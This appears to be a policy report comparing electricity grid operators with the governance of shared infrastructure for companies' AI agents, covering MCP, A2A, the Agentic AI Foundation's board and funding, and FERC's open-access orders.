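# Who should run the infrastructure that coordinates many companies' AI agents? Lessons from electricity grid operators

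## What is a shared coordination layer, and what does a grid operator do?

Companies have begun to use AI agents for buying, booking and scheduling, and these agents soon have to deal with other companies' agents. They then need shared systems for establishing whom each agent acts for, exchanging offers and making payments. These systems make up a coordination layer, and the body that runs it day to day and applies its rules is its operator. An operator can see every participant's offers and, in many cases, decides who gets the business. The electricity industry has faced the same problem for decades. Across much of the United States, competing power companies send their electricity over a shared network, and an independent organisation, the grid operator, controls the flows and runs the market. Grid operators provide the longest record available for judging who should operate a coordination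 layer for AI agents.

### Agents and what they need in common

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that works for a person or a company in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools, observing the result and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a language model that answers one question and stops is not an agent.

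Much of the research on making agents safe tries to change the agent itself, through training or instructions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that this would not be enough once agents from different developers interacted. They proposed "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect each other and everyone else. They compared it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which improve road safety through the road system rather than through driver training.

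They give this infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held accountable for them, much as a number plate ties a car to its driver. Interaction covers channels for agents to communicate, ways for a human to step in, and mechanisms that hold agents to their commitments. Response deals with harm after it happens, through incident reports and "rollbacks" that undo what an agent did.

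A coordination layer, as this report uses the term, covers only what different companies share, whereas Chan and colleagues also count systems inside a single firm. It includes the market itself, where offers are matched to needs and bills are settled, which has no entry of its own in their catalogue. The market is the part of the job where the most money changes hands and where grid operators have the most experience.

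### An exchange for truckloads

Suppose shippers' agents need 60 truckloads carried in a given hour. Five hauliers have agents on one exchange. A offers 40 trucks, B offers 30, C and D offer 20 each, and E offers 10. Each truck carries one load. A asks 110 a load and the other four ask 100.

If the exchange buys the cheapest trucks first, A gets nothing, because the others have 80 trucks between them and the shippers need only 60. The price is 100, but that doesn't determine which 60 of those 80 trucks get the work. One rule would share the loads in proportion, so that over time B, C, D and E each fill three quarters of their trucks. Another would take the largest offers first to keep the number of contracts low. B would then fill all 30 of its trucks, C and D would share the other 30 loads, and E would get none. Both rules are defensible, so someone has to choose between them.

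The exchange needs much more than a pricing rule. The table lists eight functions of a coordination layer, each beside the closest entry in Chan and colleagues' catalogue.

| Function | On the haulage exchange | Nearest entry in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exchange checks that an agent offering C's trucks really acts for C | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs |
| Discovery | A shipper's agent finds the hauliers that serve its route | None, though an agent ID can carry the details |
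| Messaging | Offers and orders arrive in a format that every agent can read | Inter-agent communication |
| Matching and allocation | The exchange picks 60 trucks out of 120 and sets the price | None |
| Payment | Shippers pay in and hauliers receive their share | None; commitment devices come closest |
| Monitoring | The exchange looks for false offers and for hauliers whose prices move together | Incident reporting, in part |
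| Suspension | The exchange shuts out an agent that keeps selling trucks it does not have | Certification, where the certifier can revoke it |
| Dispute handling | Somebody decides who bears the cost when a truck fails to arrive | Rollbacks, in part |

The example is invented, but parts of it already exist. In November 2026 the freight company Flexport opened its platform to its clients' AI agents, which can now search rates on any route and book at a negotiated price, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026), which is based on the company's own announcement. Reid and colleagues describe agents from the firm HappyRobot that negotiate rates with hauliers for freight operators, including DHL and Ryder. People still mostly handle the hauliers' side of those conversations. The next step would be an exchange where agents act for both sides,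 with an operator between them.

### A protocol and a running service

Flexport's service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools and data. A second protocol, Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A), lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Both are published formats that anyone can implement, as anyone can write an email program, but someone still has to run the services that use them. An industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, maintains MCP's specification, which is a different job from running a freight exchange. Flexport's clients use this open format to reach a platform that one company owns and runs.

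The formats settle little about governance. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared the specifications of five protocols, including MCP and A2A, with six things a group needs in order to govern itself: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. Each protocol could earn two points per item for full support or one for partial support, for a maximum of 12. None scored more than 2. All five lacked voting, a record of dissent, and escalation to a human. Three had something that resembled membership, but none had a procedure for admitting or removing members. Under A2A, for instance, an agent belongs as soon as it has published a card describing itself.

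Kang and Diponegoro have in mind agents that debate and vote on a joint decision, such as whether a software design meets compliance rules. A haulage exchange does not need agents to debate, but the finding on membership still applies. If E's agent keeps selling trucks that E does not have, nothing in the message format can remove it from the exchange, so whoever runs the exchange must. A better format would not fix this. A2A has an extension mechanism that could carry rules on membership and voting (nobody had proposed such an extension when Kang and Diponegoro wrote), but someone would still have to apply a rule for removing members. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side, and lists delegation policies, supervision points and auditability among the things agent services need by default.

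Directories of agents offer some evidence on whether a sufficiently decentralised design could do without an operator, because their builders have tried several arrangements. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including the four below. The MCP Registry is a central list. To add an entry, a publisher must log in through the code-hosting site GitHub and, if the entry's name is tied to a web domain, prove control of that domain. Microsoft runs Entra Agent ID as a managed directory for businesses. A2A needs no central list, since each company can post its agents' cards at a standard address on its own website. The AGNTCY directory spreads its index over many computers and uses cryptographic signatures so that a user can check an entry without trusting the computer that supplied it.

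So identity and discovery can work without a single operator, though the people who run AGNTCY nodes often restrict which other nodes they will deal with, which divides the gatekeeping among them. Matching is harder to divide, because assigning sixty loads to five hauliers at one price requires a single result each hour that everyone involved accepts. A program can calculate that result, but someone has to choose the program and change it when the hauliers complain.

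### Three tiers of governance

Some groups of agents don't need an outside operator. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds both agents whenever two meet.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. For example, a haulier whose dispatch agent talks to its own maintenance agent can rewrite or switch off either one.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents. The rules have two parts: a binding agreement between the companies, which covers matters such as liability and dispute resolution, and shared technical systems that carry and check messages. The agreement needs a clause on disputes because otherwise each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly, which leads to deadlock.

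In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They treat each other as untrusted by default, and any order comes from standards that people adopt voluntarily.

The haulage exchange belongs to the federated tier, which can include very different exchanges. Reid and colleagues distinguish arrangements that participants set up by mutual agreement from those in which a single mediating party sets the terms. They also distinguish participants who want the same outcome from those who want to get the better of each other, as hauliers bidding for the same loads do. The framework does not settle whether the hauliers should write the rules together or accept a mediator's, or who that mediator should be. It excludes market failures, and it counts a platform that brings in its own agents as one more participant. That is a reasonable simplification for studying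 how agents go wrong together, but it leaves out an operator that also owns trucks, which is the hardest case when deciding who should run the exchange.

There is still time to consider that case, because the rules for most shared exchanges have not been written. In interviews with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, even internally, and tightly restricted the tasks of the agents they let outsiders deal with.

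### How an electricity grid works

In an electricity system, power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution lines deliver it to homes and most businesses. Originally one company, a vertically integrated utility, ran all three in its own territory under state regulation. In many regions, generators now compete on price. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity*, a briefing for the US Congress updated in August 2026, traces this change to a 1978 law that let certain independent producers into generation and a 1992 law that promoted competition further. Utilities still own most of the wires, because nobody wants to build a second set beside the first, so a generator may have to reach its customers over a rival's lines.

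The grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must match their supply to what customers use from second to second. When supply and use diverge, the frequency of the current moves away from its set value, and equipment begins to disconnect to avoid damage. One company's breakdown can then spread to everyone on the grid. Power lines also have limited capacity, so a city can't draw more electricity from a cheap power plant if the line between them is already full.

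Somebody therefore has to watch the whole system and tell power plants when to run. In much of the United States, a grid operator does this. American law calls it an independent system operator (ISO) or a regional transmission organization (RTO), two terms that now mean nearly the same thing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates grid operators, describes them as non-profit organisations that ["continuously keep supply and demand in balance"](FERC).

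FERC regulates six of the grid operators, which together manage the daily transmission needs of 190 million people, according to FERC's guide to the markets. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Most of Texas has a separate operator, ERCOT, which the state regulates because its grid does not connect to other states' grids.

A grid operator decides which plants run by holding auctions. In the day-ahead market, it schedules plants to meet the next day's forecast demand, which gives large plants time to start up. In the real-time market, it adjusts the schedule, often every 5 to 15 minutes, to account for plant breakdowns and hotter weather than expected. FERC's guide gives an example of one hour with three plants. The cheapest can supply 600 megawatts and bids $50 per megawatt-hour, the next can supply 300 and bids $100, and the most expensive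 can supply 150 and bids $150. If customers need 500 megawatts, only the cheapest plant runs, and it earns $50 per megawatt-hour. If they need 825, the operator also runs the $100 plant, and both plants earn $100. If they need 975, all three plants run and earn $150.

Under this single clearing price, the most expensive plant that the system needs sets the price for every plant that runs. Its defenders say that it rewards plants with low costs and so encourages companies to build more. FERC's guide acknowledges that not everyone accepts this argument in all circumstances. The haulage exchange can work the same way. If the shippers need 90 loads instead of 60, the exchange must take 10 of A's trucks, and the price of all 90 loads rises to 110. Because one haulier's asking price can change what everyone pays, hauliers have a reason to study how the auction works, and the operator has a reason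 to study their behaviour.

Grid operators "do not own infrastructure", according to a flyer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Utilities and other transmission owners keep the lines, and the operator directs the power that flows over them. FERC bars the operator's staff from having ties to the companies that trade in its market, a requirement that Berkeley Lab's *Market Structure* links to the operator's incentive to give everyone fair access. FERC also requires a decision-making process free of control by any participant or class of participants, according to *The Evolution of Participatory Policy-Making for Regional Power Grids* (Johnson, Lenhart and Blumsack, 2023). But operators still depend on these companies to join voluntarily as members.

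### The tariff and the two ways to change it

A grid operator's prices and terms are set out in a binding rulebook called the tariff, and changes to it take effect only through FERC. The commission's power comes from the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales (sales between power suppliers and utilities). The states kept authority over most of the rest, including the rates that households pay.

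Section 205 of the Act is the ordinary route for a change. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires rates and the rules that affect them to be just and reasonable, and forbids undue preference to any person. A utility, such as a grid operator, files its proposed change and normally gives sixty days' notice. FERC may suspend the change for up to five months while it holds a hearing. If it has not decided by then, the change takes effect, although FERC can later order refunds of a price increase that it finds unjustified. Since 2018 a change has also counted as accepted when the notice period expires because the commissioners have split two against two, so both delay and deadlock tend to favour the utility that filed.

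The filer has to show only that its proposal is just and reasonable. Several rules may meet that standard. FERC must generally accept the filer's choice among them, even if the commissioners would have preferred another (Altenburg, 2026, *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*). The commissioners can reject a proposal that fails the standard, but they generally cannot replace it with their own.

Everyone else uses section 206, under which anyone may complain to FERC about an existing rule and FERC may open a case itself. The U.S. Code requires the complainant or FERC to prove that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable, unduly discriminatory or preferential. Showing that a better rule exists is not enough. PJM (2024), in a fact sheet for its members, calls this "a significantly higher legal standard" than the one under section 205. If FERC finds that the standard is met, it sets the replacement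 rule, which need not be the one the complainant wanted.

The right to file under section 205, called a filing right, is therefore valuable, and companies fight over it. PJM holds this right over most of its transmission tariff, but the transmission owners alone control certain provisions. PJM can also use section 205 to change its Operating Agreement, which covers member voting among other things, but only if a committee of members approves. If the committee refuses, PJM's board has to use section 206 and prove that PJM's own agreement is unjust. FERC cannot solve this by ordering a filing, because courts have repeatedly held that it has no power to force utilities to make one, according to a July 2026 opinion piece in Utility Dive.

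Suppose the haulage exchange had a regulator with the same two routes, its rulebook gave the largest offers priority, and B held the filing right. E could propose sharing the loads in proportion, but even if the regulator agreed that this was fairer, E would lose unless it could prove that the existing rule was unjust. If E held the filing right, it would only have to show that proportional sharing was reasonable. The result would depend on which haulier was entitled to file, even though the regulator and the two competing rules were the same.

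### What the comparison can offer

Applying lessons from electricity grids to AI agents is an argument by analogy. No grid operator has run an exchange for AI agents, and no published proposal appears to have worked through the comparison. Chan and colleagues look to roads and the internet, while Reid and colleagues mention aviation, where an international body sets common rules for flights that cross borders. Electricity is a useful comparison because the parties are in closely matching positions. Competing firms depend on one system, its operator allocates business among them many times a day, and one firm's fault can spread to the rest. Reid and colleagues list collusion between pricing algorithms and errors that pass between companies' agents among the dangers of the federated tier, and grid operators have had to deal with versions of both. However, grid rules that exist because of the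 physics of alternating current may have no place on a haulage exchange.

Four features of the grid's design matter when choosing an operator. *Neutrality* means that the operator has no stake in which participant wins; on the haulage exchange, it would own no trucks. *Board composition* covers who directs the operator, who chooses those people, and how far participants may vote on the rules that bind them. A *market monitoring* unit checks bids and prices for signs of manipulation and reports to the regulator. *Reliability mandates* are rules that everyone connected to the system must follow, so that a fault at one company does not bring down the others. Somebody needs the power to enforce them.

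## Who controls the systems that companies' agents share today?

As of late 2026, no single organisation runs the coordination layer. An industry foundation looks after the main protocols, and eight companies, most of them large AI or cloud businesses, have guaranteed seats on its board. Other companies run the directories, marketplaces, payment schemes and hosting services that agents need to do business, each on its own terms. A haulier joining an exchange like the one described earlier would depend on several of these companies, and none of them would be accountable to the exchange.

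### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three donated projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a free program for running agents. MCP was already widely used. Model Context Protocol (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers, which are programs that each give agents access to a particular tool or database.

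Google launched A2A in April 2025 and then gave it to the Linux Foundation. That August, IBM merged a competing protocol into it. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 with the backing of more than 150 organisations, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba each donated a project to the foundation, bringing its total to ten, according to Deutscher's *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (2026).

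Membership grew just as fast. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named 49 members at its launch and had 146 by February 2026. By August it had more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

### Seats, dues and decisions

Companies get seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board mainly by paying for them. The foundation has eight Platinum memberships, each of which costs $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation and guarantees a board seat. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight at the launch. The foundation now lists the tier as unavailable, so other companies cannot buy a guaranteed seat.

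Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared board seat, which went to Zhong Wu of Shopify in January 2026. Silver members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. They can nominate people to committees, but their listed benefits include no board seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join for free but cannot vote. All these benefits are subject to the foundation's charter, and the foundation can change them at any time.

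Influence on the board does not exactly match the dues members pay, and joining early brought more influence than the difference in price accounts for. The foundation had announced 36 Gold members by February 2026, including American Express and JPMorgan Chase. At list prices, their dues would total $7.2 million, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members, who have eight guaranteed seats.

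The board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. A separate Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It too has eight members, one from each Platinum company, as Nalley explained in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026). It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. The board has also created seven working groups on subjects such as agent identity, security and commerce, and members of every tier can join them. The groups send proposals to the board and the committee, where the Platinum companies have most of the known seats.

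David Nalley, who wrote that account, became the board's chair in February 2026. He is director of developer experience at AWS, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and AWS sells a service that hosts agents. FERC's independence rules would bar a grid operator from having such a chair. But the foundation publishes formats and code and does not decide which company's agent wins an order, so his tie to AWS matters much less there than it would at an exchange.

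### What the maintainers keep

Each project keeps control of its technical direction and daily work, and neither the board nor the Technical Committee writes the protocols. In MCP's case, a small group of engineers called maintainers has this control.

The Model Context Protocol governance document gives final authority to two Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision by the other maintainers. They also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, a group that meets every two weeks to vote on changes to the protocol. The group has six members besides the two leads. All of them serve as individuals with no term limit, and no company has a reserved seat.

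Anthropic nevertheless has a strong position because it employs both Lead Maintainers: David Soria Parra, an engineer, and Den Delimarsky, who took up the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Engineers from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the Core Maintainers, so Anthropic's competitors take part in the discussion and the vote. However, the two Lead Maintainers can overrule the Core Maintainers, although they are expected to give their reasons publicly.

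Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to these governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. The Lead Maintainers have something close to a filing right on the grid, because the others can block a proposal but cannot make one. A grid company without the filing right can complain to FERC under section 206, but MCP's other maintainers have no regulator to turn to.

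They can, however, leave and publish a rival version, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy and change the protocol. That threat puts some pressure on the leads, though a rival version would be of little use until the thousands of existing servers supported it.

A2A's founders instead gave votes to companies. Under the rules as of March 2026, its steering committee had eight seats, each belonging to a named company, including Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP, according to *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. Each company keeps its vote if its representative resigns. Under MCP's rules, the vote stays with the person, who may change employers, as Delimarsky did when he left Microsoft and later joined Anthropic. A2A's rule makes the balance between companies more predictable, but it also protects the position of the companies that joined first.

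Whoever controls these projects cannot shut a haulier's agent out of a market, since anyone may use the formats. Two of the ten projects, agentgateway and Agent Router, are gateway programs that control traffic between agents, AI models and tools, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page. Even with these, the foundation cannot shut an agent out, because it publishes the code and the company that installs it decides which agents get through.

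### Directories, marketplaces, payments and gateways

The power to exclude lies with the organisations that run services on top of the formats.

| Service | Who sets the terms | Who can exclude a participant |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The protocol's maintainers | The maintainers, but only from their own list |
| Company directory, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID | Microsoft and the business using it | Either of them |
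| Agent marketplace | The company that owns it | The owner |
| Card payments | The card network, through its member banks | The network or a bank |
| Payments in digital tokens | The seller and the token's issuer | The seller, by refusing; some issuers, by freezing tokens |
| Cloud hosting and gateways | The cloud company and its customer | Either of them |

**Directories.** The MCP Registry is the only important directory close to the foundation, because the protocol's own project maintains it. Its login and domain checks help establish who published an entry, but not whether the tool is safe. Other directories have their own owners and rules, so a publisher removed from one can often keep publishing in another.

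**Marketplaces.** AWS, Google and Microsoft run stores where businesses can get agents made by other companies, and each decides what its store lists. Services where agents do business with a company, such as Flexport's freight platform, also have a single owner. In both cases, the owner may have its own products to promote and so a reason to favor them over competitors' products, a practice called self-preferencing.

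Several groups are competing to set the rules for payments made by agents. Google and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent agree on an order over A2A, and the payments protocol establishes that the shopper authorised it. More than 60 organisations support the payments protocol, according to the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Stripe published a competing format, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025, and Visa and Mastercard have their own programmes for recognising agents.

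If an agent pays by card, the payment still goes through the card network and the buyer's and seller's banks, whatever authorisation format the agent uses. The network writes rules that bind its member banks. The buyer's bank can decline a payment, and the seller's bank can stop serving a business that breaks the rules. A haulier could therefore lose its means of getting paid while still a member in good standing of the exchange.

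Another protocol, x402, handles very small payments between agents in digital tokens. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa, Circle, AWS and Stripe among its backers. No bank has to approve each transfer, but Circle, for example, which issues a widely used dollar-linked token, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address. Google, AWS and Cloudflare also have guaranteed seats on the foundation's board, so they have a say in both the message formats and the payment schemes.

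**Gateways and hosting.** Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and AWS's Bedrock AgentCore all support agents that use the A2A protocol. Customers decide what their agents may do, but the cloud company's contract governs the account, and if the company suspends it, the agents running on it lose contact with everyone. Phone makers are in a similar position. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, with agents inside other companies' apps, so app makers that want Celia to pass them work must meet Huawei's terms.

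Suppose haulier E runs its agent on AWS, lists it in Microsoft's directory and receives its money by card. AWS, Microsoft and E's bank could each interrupt E's trade for its own reasons, without consulting the exchange or the others. But if E keeps selling trucks it does not have, none of them is responsible for protecting the shippers. E would look like any other paying customer to AWS, and the bank might not notice a problem until the refund claims arrived.

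Banning E's agent would not be enough either, because E could start a new one the same afternoon. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability, which deter people, do not work on agents. An effective ban has to apply to the company, so somebody must keep a record of which agents belong to which company and get the other services to respect it.

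### Evidence of gaps

Security failures have already occurred in open directories, where nobody has this job. Individuals and companies run OpenClaw agents independently, with no central controller. The agents can add new abilities, called skills, from a community directory named ClawHub, where any member can publish without permission. ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills by the spring of 2026. Attackers exploited this openness in a campaign called ClawHavoc, which involved 1,184 malicious skills. In a separate incident, Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million of the access tokens that agents use to connect to it.

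Ruan attributes these incidents to missing institutions and tries to measure what is missing. The audit starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that any lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Each function divides into the same four again, which gives sixteen institutions, including one for settling disputes and one for enforcing members' duties.

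Ruan then asked four yes-or-no questions about each institution, 64 in all: whether the infrastructure for it exists, whether it has a working mechanism, whether it coordinates with the other institutions, and whether it rests on shared values. The institution for enforcement, for example, scored two out of four because OpenClaw had infrastructure and mechanisms for it but no coordination or shared values. Across the ecosystem, at most 19% of the answers were yes, or about 12 of the 64. The figure ranged from 17% to 30% when Ruan varied the scoring.

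This percentage deserves less weight than its precision suggests. One person did the scoring from public documents, so private arrangements would not have counted. Ruan also accepts that a different social theory would have produced a different list of institutions, and describes the framework as a way to organise the problem rather than a claim that evidence could refute.

All sixteen answers on coordination were no, which makes them more informative. For instance, a directory that removed a malicious publisher would have had no established way to warn a payment service. Ruan found a similar pattern in the wider infrastructure, including MCP, A2A and x402, where developers had built the technical parts but left most of the governance undone.

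OpenClaw is an open environment, though, whereas a haulage exchange would have contracts between its members. Those contracts would provide some of the missing functions but not all of them, since they don't bind the cloud company or the card network. The boundary between the two settings is also becoming less clear. Reid and colleagues found that consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' services, and a consumer can use an agent without approval from a risk department.

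### The case for the present arrangement, and against it

The strongest evidence for the foundation is how quickly competitors have worked together. Seven weeks after the launch, MCP gained an extension that lets tools display charts, forms and other interactive screens inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, building on earlier work by each side of the MCP community, and adopted it in ChatGPT and Claude. Nalley says the foundation's neutral structure made this possible. A regulator that reviewed every change for sixty days, as FERC does with a tariff, could hardly have matched that pace.

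Open formats also limit the harm that any one company can do. If a single vendor owned A2A, everyone who built on it would depend on that vendor's product plans. The foundation argues that 150 organisations, including direct competitors, would not have accepted this. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A, which gives the argument some support. A small haulier can use the same format as a large one without asking permission or paying a fee.

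Some developers thought the foundation came too early. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) quoted a user of the forum Hacker News who considered MCP, then barely a year old, too unsettled to have a foundation built around it. The user contrasted it with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, which was already proven when a similar foundation was built around it. The user also doubted that MCP could bring in the income from conferences, courses and certificates that such foundations depend on.

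The growth in membership has largely resolved the doubt about money. The foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, took the opposite view on maturity in *Catch Them Early* (2026), arguing that governance is easy to set up while a project is young and hard to add once companies have invested in it. He pointed to OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two overlapping projects whose later merger was painful because of governance rather than technology.

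In September 2026 he announced Sandbox, an entry stage for young projects. To enter, a project needs a working program, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that the technology should exist. It then has twelve months to apply for promotion. Before it is promoted, two unaffiliated organisations must use it in production, at least two must have contributed code over six months, and a member of the Technical Committee must accept its plan for growth. If it does not apply in time, the committee considers archiving it.

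These are sensible tests of whether a piece of software depends too heavily on one company, but not of whether a service built with it treats competing customers fairly. The objection about the foundation's funders carries more weight on that second question. Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell hosting for agents, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and agents themselves. A common format enlarges the market for all five, but a neutral exchange or directory might take business that one of them hopes to win, so they have less reason to fund it. The foundation's list of projects fits this explanation, since all ten are formats or software rather than running markets or payment services. It is not proof, because the foundation is only a year old and running services was never its stated purpose.

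In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Notion and NVIDIA also promised, in a letter published by Interoperable Context (2026), to support common formats that let customers move their instructions, skills and documents from one agent to another, and to develop new formats where none exist. The letter allows each platform to keep conversation histories, memories and personalisation private. It sets no deadline and names nobody to check whether the companies keep their promises.

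Under this promise, haulier C could switch to another company's agent and keep its written instructions, but it might lose what the old agent had learned about which shippers pay late. Moving to a different exchange would be harder still, because C's record of completed deliveries would be in the old exchange's files, which the letter does not cover. A haulier that dislikes its exchange also cannot take the shippers with it, whereas engineers who dislike MCP's direction can copy the code and start again.

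## Why not let one of the participants run it?

Haulier A has more trucks than any competitor, so it may be the first company to find an exchange worth building. It could offer to run the exchange, and the others might accept because nobody else has offered. Much of the American electricity industry worked this way until the 1990s. The utility that ran the lines in an area also owned power plants that competed with other users of those lines. FERC first tried to make utilities treat those users fairly by separating the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power. Three years later it decided this was not enough and asked utilities to hand control of their lines to separate organisations.

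### Plants and lines under one owner

By the mid-1990s, independent companies could often generate electricity more cheaply than the utilities. FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), known as Order 888, put the cost of power from an efficient new gas plant at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or less. Power from the large coal plants utilities had built over the previous decade typically cost 4 to 7 cents, and nuclear power cost 9 to 15. But the independent companies still needed the utilities' lines to reach their customers.

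A utility could refuse to carry competitors' power, or it could give them worse service than it gave itself. Utilities typically sold outsiders a fixed amount of capacity between two named points, but used the whole network to move power from any of their own plants to any of their customers. A few customers won access through the courts, beginning with the Supreme Court's *Otter Tail* decision in 1973. A 1992 law let FERC order a utility to carry a competitor's power, and FERC did so in 12 of the first 14 cases it decided. But each request needed its own case, and a competitor that had to litigate for access was still at a disadvantage to a utility that could use its own lines immediately.

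### Separating the staff

Order 888 required about 166 utilities to file an open-access tariff, which offered the same minimum terms to anyone who wanted to use the lines. It also required "functional unbundling", which separates a company's activities without breaking up the company. A utility had to buy transmission for its own new wholesale trades under the same tariff as everyone else. It had to state separate prices for generation, transmission and the services that keep the grid stable, and get its information about the lines from the same electronic network its customers used. A companion order separated the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power, and limited what they could tell each other.

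If A ran the haulage exchange under these rules, its agent would submit offers under the same rulebook as B's. A would publish the exchange's fee separately from its own haulage prices, and its sales staff would learn of new loads from the same feed and at the same moment as B's. A would still own both the exchange and the trucks.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice wanted FERC to go further. They argued that operators with no financial stake in generation would probably work better than internal rules, an approach called functional unbundling, and would cost less than making every utility sell its plants or its lines. FERC chose functional unbundling because it was less intrusive and there was no evidence yet that it would fail. It promised to watch the market and to reconsider if necessary.

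The order achieved a good deal. Nearly all the utilities filed tariffs, and independent companies responded by planning new power plants. In the Northeast, where people had feared a shortage of plants three years earlier, companies had proposed or begun building about 30,000 megawatts of new capacity by late 1999, almost all of it independent. FERC reported these results in *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), known as Order 2000, where it also explained why it was dissatisfied.

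### What competitors reported

Companies that depended on the utilities' lines told FERC that the utilities still treated them unfairly, in ways that were harder to prove than a refusal. In July 1999, for example, Clarksdale tried to buy 20 megawatts from the supplier Cajun Electric. The utility Entergy turned the transaction down because it calculated that the connection had no spare capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day the posted spare capacity was 1,700 megawatts. By then Cajun had sold the power to someone else.

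Another complaint concerned American Electric Power (AEP), which sold power and also decided when to cut other companies' deliveries to protect the grid. AEP told a group of Indiana towns about one such cut seven minutes after making it. That left them no time to buy replacement power at the market price of $35 per megawatt-hour, so they bought emergency power from AEP at $100. For the next few hours they paid AEP $35 rather than buy elsewhere for $17, because AEP might have cut those deliveries too. The group that reported this to FERC said that even if AEP had acted properly, the case showed why one company should not do both jobs.

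A utility that ran the lines could benefit as much from delaying a competitor's request to use them as from refusing it. Small utilities described long negotiations just to obtain a study of whether the lines could carry their power. A petition to FERC cited a utility that had quickly confirmed its own affiliate's requests while independent sellers waited much longer. Line operators could also see private information about the companies they competed with for customers. PECO, itself a utility, pointed out that this included where each competitor's power came from and where it was going.

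The utilities replied that these were anecdotes from competitors with their own reasons to complain. They blamed the disputes on scarce capacity, honest mistakes and complicated new rules, including the priority that the tariff gave to a utility's existing local customers. Duke listed cases in which FERC had cleared the utility, and noted that disputes continued in regions with independent operators. Entergy cited the 20,000 megawatts of new plants that companies had proposed in its region as evidence that mistrust was not keeping investors away.

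FERC accepted part of this. It had found serious problems with separation or information sharing at four or more utilities, but it made no general finding of bad faith. Its main concern was that nobody could reliably tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one, because a wrong capacity figure looks the same either way. FERC also had to police conversations inside private companies, which the Florida Municipal Power Agency compared to "relying on words to hold back the tide". Customers who complained faced high costs and possible retaliation, and they had usually lost the sale before any ruling.

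Suspicion itself also did harm. Some companies withheld operating data from the line owners in case the owners' sales staff saw it, which made the grid harder to run safely. Buyers had a reason to prefer the line owner's power because they expected it to get through. Even an honest utility could therefore win business because customers thought it might favor its own power.

### A separate operator

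Order 2000 asked utilities to put their lines under regional transmission organisations with four characteristics: independence from companies in the market, a large enough region, authority over how the lines are operated, and responsibility for short-term reliability. It also gave these organisations eight functions, most of which have a rough equivalent on a haulage exchange.

| Function in Order 2000 | What the operator does | Haulage equivalent |
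|---|---|---|
| Tariff administration and design | Applies the rulebook and designs charges for using the lines | The exchange's rulebook and fees |
| Congestion management | Decides whose power gets through when a line is full | Sharing out loading slots at a busy depot |
| Parallel path flow | Deals with power that spreads onto neighbouring systems | None |
| Ancillary services | Arranges reserves and other services that keep the grid stable | Standby trucks |
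| Capacity information | Calculates and publishes how much room the lines have | Publishing open loads to everyone at once |
| Market monitoring | Looks for market power and flaws in the market's design | Checking offers for signs of manipulation |
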